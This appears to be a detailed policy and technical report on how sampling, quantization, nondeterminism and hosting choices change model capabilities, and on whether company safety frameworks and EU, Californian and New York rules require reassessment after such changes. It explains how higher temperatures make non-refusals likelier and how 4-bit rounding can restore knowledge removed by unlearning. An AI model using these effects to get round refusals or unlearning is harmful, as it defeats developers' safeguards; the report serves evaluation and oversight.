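Developers often change a model's sampling or numerical precision to run it faster or more cheaply. These changes don't give the model more time or more text, and it usually stays about as capable as before or gets slightly weaker. The risk can still rise, because a cheaper model lets an attacker afford more attempts, and rounding a model's weights can restore knowledge that its developer had tried to remove.

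### How sampling changes an answer

Suppose a model receives a harmful request and has three possible first words. At a temperature of 1, it gives "Sorry" a probability of 90%, "That" 8% and "Sure" 2%. Other settings change those chances:

| Setting | "Sorry" | "That" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Temperature 2 | 69.1% | 20.6% | 10.3% |
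| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 91.8% | 8.2% | 0% |

A top-p of 0.95 removes "Sure" because the two most likely words already have a combined probability of 98%. At a temperature of 2, their combined probability is only 89.7%, so if the software applies temperature before top-p, as is common, the same top-p keeps all three words. Evaluators therefore need to test the combinations of settings that users can choose, not just each setting separately.

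A model that starts its answer with "Sure" may still decline. But a higher temperature can make rare answers several times more likely, so a refusal rate measured at one temperature may not hold at another. If users can change the temperature, the developer should test refusals at both ends of the allowed range.

Unsuitable sampling settings can also make a model look less capable than it is. After the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of these to incorrect sampling settings. Moonshot AI now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons. A safety test with the wrong settings could likewise understate a model's abilities.

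### How quantization rounds a model's numbers

Quantization rounds weights in blocks, and the available values in each block are evenly spaced. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give the step between them, for b bits, as

s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1).

Suppose the weights in a block range from −0.7 to 0.8. At 4 bits, the step s is 1.5/15, or 0.1, so the available values are −0.7, −0.6 and so on up to 0.8. A weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. At 8 bits the step is about 0.006, so no weight moves by more than 0.003. At 3 bits the step is about 0.21, and a weight can move by as much as 0.11.

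Developers can also round activations, which are the intermediate results of the model's calculations, and the KV cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recalculate them.

Liu and colleagues tested quantized reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights on three benchmarks in mathematics, one in science and one in programming. The table shows average scores for four models that DeepSeek trained on outputs from its larger model, R1.

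| Model size | 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Weights at 3 bits | Weights, activations and cache at 8 bits | Weights, activations and cache at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 47.4% | 32.1% | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| 7 billion | 63.3% | 62.2% | 56.5% | 64.2% | 52.9% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | 69.9% | 66.6% | 70.6% | 67.4% |
| 32 billion | 74.5% | 73.7% | 71.3% | 74.5% | 72.2% |

At 8 bits, or with only the weights at 4 bits, the losses are at most 2 points. More aggressive rounding causes larger losses, especially in small models. The loss also depends on the rounding method. When the researchers rounded everything to 4 bits with a different method, the largest model in the table lost 12.2 points instead of 2.3. A test record should therefore name the method as well as the number of bits.

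Lower precision can reduce a model's performance without affecting its scores on easy tests. With everything at 4 bits, the 32-billion-weight model lost 4.2 points on AIME problems, 1.4 on the mixed set MATH-500 and nothing on primary-school problems. QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, generally lost more than the DeepSeek model of the same size. This is only one pair of models, but it is a reason to be careful about applying these results to the most capable current models, whose training relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

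Changing the sampling settings can recover some of the ability a model loses at lower numerical precision. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding a 1.5-billion-weight model to 3 bits cut its MATH-500 score from 85.6% to 47.0% and made its reasoning 4.5 times as long. In 52% of its failures, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The researchers corrected many of these failures without any training by making words such as "wait" and "but" less likely during sampling. A low score from a heavily quantized model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because a user may be able to recover that ability by changing another setting.

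Average scores can also stay the same while individual answers change. *HindsightBench* (2026) tests whether models use knowledge of later events when they should decide as of an earlier date. It compares Qwen3.6-27B at three precisions, using the 8-bit version as the reference for a stability rule fixed in advance. The 4-bit version passed the rule and the 16-bit version failed, so even raising the precision can change a model's behavior enough to fail it.

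### What cheaper running buys

Liu and colleagues found that models with 4-bit weights gave better accuracy for the time spent than 8-bit or 16-bit versions, because they generated tokens faster without producing longer reasoning. Quantization also helps people with limited hardware. A 32-billion-weight model quantized to 3 bits uses about as much memory as a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits, but it scored around 17 points higher on programming problems.

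Suppose quantization lowers a model's chance of success on a hacking task from 10% to 9% per attempt but halves the cost. A budget that covered ten attempts now covers twenty. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 65% to 85%, which helps anyone who can check each attempt. The advantage may be smaller for long tasks, since Liu and colleagues found that quantized models generally gained less from extra reasoning than 16-bit models did.

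A developer that tests only one attempt at each precision would report a small loss of capability. It should also compare the two precisions at the same total cost.

### Why identical settings give different outputs

The same request often produces different answers even at a temperature of 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

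Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the model's probabilities. Different hardware or software versions can have the same effect.

The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", which a model might continue with "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another. The model then predicts every later token from different text. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites a test in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at a temperature of 0.

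At low numerical precision, benchmark scores can change noticeably with the hardware and batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of reasoning models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits, accuracy on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of up to 9 points. With calculations at 32 bits, the variation almost disappeared. The exam has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems, and scores on a larger test would vary less. Still, an evaluator who ran such a test once before and once after a server upgrade could easily mistake this noise for a gain.

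### One model on different hosts

Many companies host the same open-weight models, so comparing their versions of one model shows how much serving choices matter. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The six sold as 8-bit or "turbo" versions averaged 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 9 points lower on the 2025 AIME than the 13 listed as 16-bit.

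Those losses are much larger than the ones Liu and colleagues found at 8 bits. Hosts also differ in their hardware and software, so precision may not be the only cause. The study gives two figures for the largest gap on the AIME, 9.5 and 12.5 points, so it is better evidence that scores vary between hosts than of how much they vary.

Parikh used a much cheaper method to check 96 hosted versions of 13 open models. He asked each version 96 questions, such as "Name a color", four times and compared its one-word answers with those from other hosts. Ninety-two versions matched the advertised model, but 22 differed detectably from other hosts' versions of the same model. One host was serving Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick. Some of the differences came from reasoning settings. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on nearly every request at 11 of 15 hosts, on 38% of requests at one, and on none at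 the other three.

A difference in output doesn't necessarily mean a difference in ability. *DiFR* (2025) reports that five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B diverged from a 16-bit reference by different amounts. It warns that the cause could be heavy quantization or something harmless, such as different message formatting.

Fixing a serving problem can make a model more capable. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using newer versions of the template that formats messages for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, so that the model calls tools reliably on vLLM, a popular program for serving models. If evaluators tested an open-weight model with an outdated template, they may have underestimated what it can do as an agent. Users who update the template would then have a more capable agent than the one the safety tests measured.

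### When rounding restores removed knowledge

Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model through unlearning, which is further training meant to make it forget particular material. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization can undo this. They tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. At full precision, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but after 4-bit quantization they kept 83%.

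This happens because these methods change the weights very little. In the earlier example with steps of 0.1, suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.34 to 0.32. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.3, so quantization erases the change. More generally, if weights are spread evenly between the available values, quantization erases a change δ smaller than the step s with probability 1 − δ/s, which is 80% for a change of 0.02 at 4 bits. At 8 bits, the step is smaller than 0.02, so the change survives, although a much smaller one could still disappear.

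Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to the parts of the model that mattered most for the unwanted knowledge. This helped, but the results depended heavily on the exact training settings. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation for the failure and proposes an unlearning method that accounts for later rounding.

The experiments show that a developer can't assume unlearning tested at 16 bits will hold at 4 bits. They used BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, so they don't show how much knowledge about weapons or pathogens would return. Since users of an open-weight model choose its precision, the developer should test for removed knowledge at several precisions before release. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data avoids this problem, because the original weights then contain no knowledge of it that rounding could restore.

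Refusal training also works by adjusting an existing model's weights, so rounding could weaken it in the same way if the adjustments are small. Zhang and colleagues measured models' memory of texts, not their refusals, so developers can't use those figures to predict the size of this effect and have to measure it on their own models.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Changes to how a model is served can also degrade its behavior unintentionally. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude models worse in August and early September 2025.

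The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for the upcoming million-token context window. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how traffic was distributed increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request sent to the wrong server, and their later messages were likely to go to the same server.

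The second fault began on 25 August and came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and errors in code.

The third fault started around the same time, after Anthropic updated its sampling software. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could differ on which token was most likely. An earlier workaround had hidden a deeper bug in the fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. When engineers removed the workaround, the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Whether the bug appeared depended on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were running.

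Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not pick up the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a bad token may not change the final score. Averages also hide faults that affect only some requests. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers and accuracy on those requests fell by 10 points, the overall score would fall by 1.6 points. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between hardware platforms.

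Anthropic fixed the routing, added a test for unexpected characters and switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method for finding the most likely tokens. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and began running quality checks continuously on the systems that customers use. A fault that switched off a safety classifier for 1% of requests would be at least as easy to miss as these faults, which made the models worse.

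### A short equivalence test

Before changing how it serves a model, a developer can run the old and new configurations on the same prompts and check that any difference is acceptably small. The prompts should include the hardest and longest dangerous tasks, because short, easy ones may not reveal the effects of quantization. Moonshot AI's checks for outside hosts include the 2025 AIME because its long answers reveal damage that doesn't show up on short benchmarks.

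The developer first runs the old configuration several times at different levels of server load to measure how much results vary when the configuration stays the same. It then runs the new configuration the same number of times and compares the two using limits it set beforehand. The limits below are only examples.

| What to compare | Example of a pass |
|---|---|
| Success on dangerous tasks | The gain is less than 3 points |
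| Unsafe answers to harmful requests, over repeated attempts | The increase is less than 0.5 points |
| Correct answers about knowledge the developer tried to remove | The gain is less than 2 points |
| Individual prompts whose result changed | No more changes than between two sets of runs of the old configuration |
| Success on dangerous tasks with equal spending | The gain is less than 3 points |

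For the rows with a limit in points, the whole 95% confidence interval should be below the limit. Suppose the new configuration scores 1 point higher on dangerous tasks. If the interval runs from −0.8 to 2.8 points, the configuration passes because the whole interval is below the 3-point limit. If it runs from −4 to 6, the difference isn't statistically significant, but the configuration still fails because a gain of 6 points remains plausible. The developer then needs more tasks or runs to narrow the interval.

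A cheap comparison of outputs, like the one-word questions in Parikh's $7.20 audit, can catch a wrong model or a changed reasoning setting before the expensive tests begin. But passing it doesn't rule out other changes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that outputs often reveal a drop in numerical precision from 16 to 4 bits, depending on the model and the questions, but don't reveal small changes in temperature.

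The developer should run the refusal tests through the complete product, with classifiers and monitoring on, and repeat a smaller version of the whole test on the live service after launch. A test server would not have shown Anthropic's routing fault, which affected only requests passing through the production system.

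## What company frameworks and laws say about such changes

Depending on the company's safety framework and the law, a developer may have no duty to reassess a model that a new setting has made more capable. Companies and legislators wrote most of these rules with new models in mind, so it is often unclear whether a higher effort level or a longer context window on old weights requires reassessment. The EU's code of practice covers such changes most directly because it explicitly mentions inference compute. OpenAI's framework has broader wording that can cover them. It is less clear whether Google's and Anthropic's frameworks do, and California lets each developer decide what counts as a substantial modification.

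Company frameworks began as voluntary promises. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Meta, xAI and Microsoft.

### When a company has to test again

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. A Safeguards Report lists the ways a product could cause severe harm and the evidence that its protections work. The framework covers, for example, "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as allowing users to fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding significant new features, if the change is large enough that earlier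 reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Its examples don't include a higher effort level or a parallel mode, but either could be a significant new feature.

The exception for existing Safeguards Reports matters most for the strongest models. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If a model already counts as High and has a Safeguards Report for that level, a new mode that makes it much better at hacking may need no new assessment, as long as the model has no plausible chance of reaching Critical and the old report still fits the product. A smaller gain could matter more if the mode also weakens the monitoring that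 the report relies on.

OpenAI doesn't put a number on "significant", and its internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. According to a footnote, quantized versions of a model that did not cross the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This fits the evidence that quantization usually makes models slightly weaker, but a developer that relied on unlearning would still have a reason to check.

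OpenAI (2026) still called its April 2025 framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published a separate document in May 2026 on meeting Californian and European rules.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another full assessment if Google decides that it is a "substantial modification". The version must have "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", and Google must believe that these changes could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

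A new setting could meet both conditions, but Google's routine checks for such increases "upon the completion of a post-training run". Google uses general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin, and may add shortened versions of its dangerous-capability tests. Raising a token limit on finished weights involves no post-training run, so it doesn't trigger a check under this routine.

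It's also unclear whether two inference configurations of one checkpoint count as different versions under Google's framework. Its glossary treats checkpoints and versions as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, but doesn't address inference configurations. Google monitors models after release and can update its risk assessments in response, so the framework allows it to test a new setting but doesn't clearly require it to.

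In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The current version has no fixed interval.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, so a model with a new setting is reviewed even if nobody decides that the setting was important. But each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic raised a limit the day after that date, and the next report came six months after the last, about seven months could pass before a Risk Report covered the model with its new limit.

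Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy's rules on timing don't mention inference settings, so it is unclear whether adding a new mode to a released model counts as deploying a model. Even if it does, a mode that brought an older model almost up to the level of the newest one would not require an analysis, however large the jump, because the comparison is with every model already analysed.

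A different commitment covers changes to safeguards. If Anthropic departs from the protections it described in a Risk Report, it has to track and report noteworthy changes, and should try to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. If longer runs meant that its monitoring covered less of a model's work, this commitment could apply even though the model was no more capable.

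Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) came closer to covering improved settings. It called for a full assessment when a model became notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out capability. Better scaffolds and longer reasoning could count towards the second condition. Anthropic measured this condition in calendar time because it had no good way to measure the improvements themselves. It replaced this approach in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, examines the change in detail.

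Meta, xAI and Microsoft gave less guidance on such changes in their 2025 frameworks. Microsoft scheduled its first round of checks during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment. A later change of settings comes after all three, so it is left to Microsoft's monitoring of released models. Meta defined its thresholds by whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. That definition can apply to any configuration, but it helps more with judging a test result than with deciding when to run the test. xAI required the product itself to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, a test it could easily repeat at a new effort level.

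### How much the first assessment should cover

The wording of a trigger matters less if the developer has already tested the model at its strongest. OpenAI aims to measure everything a capable attacker could get out of a model. Its tests use "the highest-capability tier of system settings", the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even if OpenAI does this well, the results don't automatically cover a higher tier added later.

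OpenAI's framework treats any single round of tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, and commits the company to tracking new techniques and reassessing its evaluations "as needed". This leaves OpenAI to decide how much better a technique has to be before it reruns the tests. The company says it relies more on automated tests partly because advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before. Automated tests would be easy enough to repeat for a new setting, with slower expert studies kept for cases where the automated results are worrying.

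Google likewise tries to test its models with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", so that the tests reflect the systems people are likely to build. It warns that other people may work much harder to elicit a model's abilities than Google does when assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations should be conservative. However, "appropriate" is open to interpretation, and the right amount of inference compute varies between models.

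Google sets its alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels to leave a margin for what its tests miss. A model should then trigger an alert before a later model reaches a critical level between assessments. If progress becomes too fast for this margin, Google can test more often or adjust the thresholds.

A new setting can use up the buffer without any training. Suppose the critical level corresponds to 60% on a set of hacking tasks, the alert threshold is 50% and a model scores 45%. If each doubling of the token budget adds 5.4 points, as in AISI's hypothetical example, one doubling raises the score to 50.4%, just past the alert threshold. Three doublings, an eightfold increase, raise it to 61.2%, past the critical level. A developer that made this increase between assessments would have used up the whole margin it had kept for future models.

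### Thresholds that depend on cost

A few capability thresholds depend partly on cost, so a model that becomes cheaper to run can cross them without getting better at any task. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, which it defines as within a factor of five. Google has a similar critical level for a model that can automate the work of any of its AI research teams at roughly comparable total cost.

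A model that could do all the work of Anthropic's researchers, but at eight times their cost, would not meet this part of the threshold. If quantization and faster serving then halved the model's cost without making it worse, it would cost four times as much as the researchers and would meet this part. A test that compared only success rates before and after the change would show no difference. For these thresholds, a developer has to record the cost of each success and recalculate it whenever serving becomes much cheaper.

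Most misuse thresholds have no explicit price, although cost still limits how many attempts an attacker can afford.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including evaluating the models and reducing their risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined, though it remains subject to the Act.

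The Code covers inference settings in three places. First, signatories choose points in a model's life at which they will run quick, mostly automated evaluations. The Code lists inference compute as one way to define these points, along with time, training compute, user access and others. A company could, for example, commit to rerunning the evaluations whenever it raises the maximum token budget tenfold.

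Second, a signatory must update its Model Report, the risk assessment it sends to the EU's AI Office, if something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. One example in the Code is a material change in a model's capabilities through more training, new tools or increased inference compute. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full new risk assessment before releasing the change. Google's condition for a substantial modification is almost the same, but the Code explicitly lists inference compute as a possible cause.

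Third, the Code requires evaluators to adjust test-time compute, scaffolding and tools so that they don't underestimate the model. Evaluators must match the skill of likely attackers and the way people will use the product. A developer that tested a model at low effort and sold it at high effort would fall short of this standard before any setting changed.

Under the Code, an increase in inference compute requires a new report only if it makes a material difference. The Code doesn't define that in percentage points, so the developer still has to judge. Companies must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing about the model has changed.

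California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in a published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

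It is debatable whether a change of settings could count as modifying a model under California's law. The law's definition of the compute that counts lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", which suggests changes to the weights. But the law does not stop a developer from adopting a broader definition. Large developers must follow the framework they publish, so if a company included changed deployment conditions in its framework, California's attorney general could enforce that otherwise voluntary trigger, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A cautious company therefore gains legal protection by defining modification narrowly, which is presumably the opposite of what the state wants.

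SB 53 is also mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to summarise the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, but doesn't specify which tests, token budgets or effort levels they must use.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it focuses on new and substantially modified frontier models, so it also leaves open whether changes to inference settings are covered.

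The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, announced on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, none of which determines when a model needs new tests. An auditor could still check whether a company follows its own triggers for new tests. The White House said on 3 December that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and those could be more specific.

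| Rule | What triggers a new assessment or report | Can a change of settings do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A significant change in deployment conditions that makes earlier reports inapplicable | Yes, if it could reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address |
| Google | A new model, or a later version with a material gain that undermines the case for accepting its risks | Unclear, and routine checks follow training runs |
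| Anthropic | A report every 3–6 months, and an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model | Unclear for the extra analysis, but the next regular report covers the model |
| EU Code of Practice | A change that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | Yes, and the Code names inference compute |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Depends on the developer's published criteria |
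| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Unclear, and not in force until January 2027 |
| White House Accord | No trigger among the commitments on controls, audits and oversight | Not through those commitments |

### Why training-compute thresholds miss these changes

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models their rules cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (additions and multiplications). California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶. Changing a model's settings after training does not increase its training compute.

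A rough calculation shows how small inference is by comparison. Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token of training text, and running the model takes about 2 per weight for each token it processes. A model with 100 billion weights, all of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the EU's threshold. A hacking attempt of 50 million tokens, the limit in AISI's short cyber tests, needs

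2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁷ = 10¹⁹ operations.

That is less than a millionth of the training compute, so adding it to the training total would make no noticeable difference, however much the extra tokens improved the model's chances of success. Adding up everyone's use of the model wouldn't work either, because a popular chatbot could pass 10²⁵ operations by answering a huge number of simple questions. The total would measure the chatbot's popularity rather than what it can do in a single run.

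The European Commission counts some inference towards training compute. If a developer uses a model to generate synthetic data and then trains on that data, the compute used to generate it counts because it helps shape the weights. Compute used to answer customers' questions is excluded.

Compute also determines when a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. The coding tool Kiro raised its context limit for two Claude models to a million tokens. Changing a limit uses no training compute, so Kiro's maker would not take on these duties under this threshold.

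The AI Act's duties already apply to a model above the threshold, and the Code's triggers determine when its developer has to assess it again. The developer of a model just below the threshold, however, may not have to assess systemic risk at first release, and a later increase in reasoning effort won't move the model above the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including benchmark results and number of users, but someone first has to notice that the model has become more capable.

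### Can inference count as extra training?

Toby Ord argues that inference scaling undermines training-compute thresholds because people can make a model more capable after training has ended. A law meant to catch every model above a certain level of ability would then miss some that reach it only with a large inference budget. He offers a rough conversion: add the orders of magnitude of pre-training compute to 0.7 times those of inference compute. If C is the training compute and a model runs with r times its original inference budget, this gives an effective total of

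log₁₀ C + 0.7 × log₁₀ r.

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations is at half the EU's threshold. If its developer allows ten times as much inference, the formula multiplies the effective total by 10^0.7, or about five, which makes the model comparable to one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. With a hundred times as much inference, it is comparable to a model trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold too.

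The research Ord cites supports factors from about 0.5 to 1, and 0.7 is in the middle of that range. In the example with a hundred times more inference, the equivalent training compute could range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so whether the model exceeds California's threshold depends on the factor used.

A single conversion number also can't describe both AISI's hacking tasks, where larger budgets kept helping, and its medical tasks, where they hardly helped. A regulator worried about several dangers would need several such numbers, and none could hold indefinitely because real scores level off.

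The conversion would also be hard to write into law in practice, because a developer knows C when it finishes training, but each user may later choose a different r. The law would have to either assume a maximum budget for every model or treat the same weights as regulated for one customer and unregulated for another.

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defends training compute thresholds by arguing that, at the same inference budget, a model with more training should usually perform better. Training compute can therefore still indicate which models deserve the most attention, even if everyone now uses much more inference. MIRI also found that performance levels off as token budgets grow, which strengthens the argument because the plateau limits how much extra inference can improve a weakly trained model.

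AISI's short hacking exercises support this only indirectly. Larger budgets widened the newer models' lead, but those models also benefit from better data and training methods, not just more compute.

But MIRI's comparison assumes that models get equal amounts of inference compute, which isn't true in practice. A model just below the threshold that works for a hundred times as long could outperform a model just above it that runs on default settings. A regulator could lower the threshold to allow for the largest plausible increase in inference compute. Under Ord's factor of 0.7, allowing for a hundredfold increase would mean dividing the EU's threshold by about 25, to 4 × 10²³ operations. That would cover many more models, most of which nobody would ever run with that much inference compute.

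Ord and MIRI can both be right, because Ord asks whether a fixed threshold still corresponds to a fixed level of danger, while MIRI asks whether training compute still separates stronger models from weaker ones. Neither answer helps a developer that is about to raise a limit on an existing model, because the change won't affect the model's training compute. The decision to reassess has to depend on something that can change, such as the token budget or a new test result.

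## How developers have treated these changes

OpenAI has released "Pro" versions of at least five of its reasoning models. These versions spend more compute on an answer than the ordinary ones. OpenAI's system cards therefore show how it has handled much the same change several times. Google and Anthropic offer fewer clear cases because they released several of their new modes and effort levels together with new weights.

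| OpenAI release | Date | Safety results published for the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | None. OpenAI referred readers to o3's card |
| GPT-5 Pro | August 2025 | Biology |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | None that Mahajan and Wang could find |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None that Mahajan and Wang could find |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Four tests in biology and biochemistry, one in hacking |
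| Dots, agents that run GPT-6 Astra with a time budget | September 2026 | Obedience to restrictions, honesty, resistance to hijacking, monitoring |

### From o3-pro to GPT-5.4 Pro

For GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI used the ordinary model's results as proxies and didn't repeat its tests of refusals, factual errors, deception and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads).

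OpenAI made an exception for biology because the model was near the High threshold. The company was already treating gpt-5-thinking as High as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The safeguards for that level were therefore in place regardless of the Pro version's score.

The written results suggest that the Pro setting added little. OpenAI reports that o3 did best on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, and that gpt-5-thinking did best on TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether models can find mistakes in unpublished lab procedures. If OpenAI ran the Pro version on both tests, as its policy implies, then the Pro version, which uses parallel compute, did no better than the ordinary version on TroubleshootingBench.

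OpenAI left the Pro version out of its cyber-range tests, in which a model attacks a simulated network. Other models' results in these tests show how much the number of attempts can matter. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product, failed all 16 tries at one of the easier scenarios when it launched, but succeeded once in 30 tries for the GPT-5 card. A model with a true success rate of one in 30 has a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so the earlier failures were weak evidence that ChatGPT agent could not complete the scenario.

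The length of each attempt may have mattered too. gpt-5-thinking-mini did better on the range than gpt-5-thinking, and OpenAI thinks the likely reason is that gpt-5-thinking typically stopped sooner. Both results are reasons to check before applying one setting's cyber score to another, though neither shows that GPT-5 Pro was better at hacking.

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only the Thinking version. Mahajan and Wang were watching for this because they had accidentally run LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, spending $6,000. The Pro version did noticeably better. On questions about scientific figures, it did about as well without tools as Claude Opus 4.6 did with them. Mahajan and Wang looked for OpenAI's own safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro and found none.

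GPT-5.2 Pro came out on 11 December 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Mahajan and Wang's best guess was that the strongest system available for some biology tasks with both helpful and harmful uses had gone about two months without published safety tests.

They corrected their post after readers pointed them to OpenAI's statements about o3-pro and GPT-5. They accepted that Pro was probably a scaffold on the same weights, and that others had already raised the problem. But they kept their main recommendation, that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation should run quick, independent tests of such releases. OpenAI's exception for GPT-5 showed that the ordinary model's results aren't always enough. Outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed the same exception, or whether OpenAI had tested it privately.

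The correction refutes the most alarming version of the complaint, that OpenAI had released an entirely unassessed model. It also suggests a plausible defence. GPT-5.4 Thinking already counted as High in both biology and cybersecurity, so the Pro version would have needed stronger safeguards only if it came close to Critical. If that was OpenAI's reasoning, it could have answered most of the criticism with one sentence in the card.

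### What OpenAI tested on GPT-5.5 Pro

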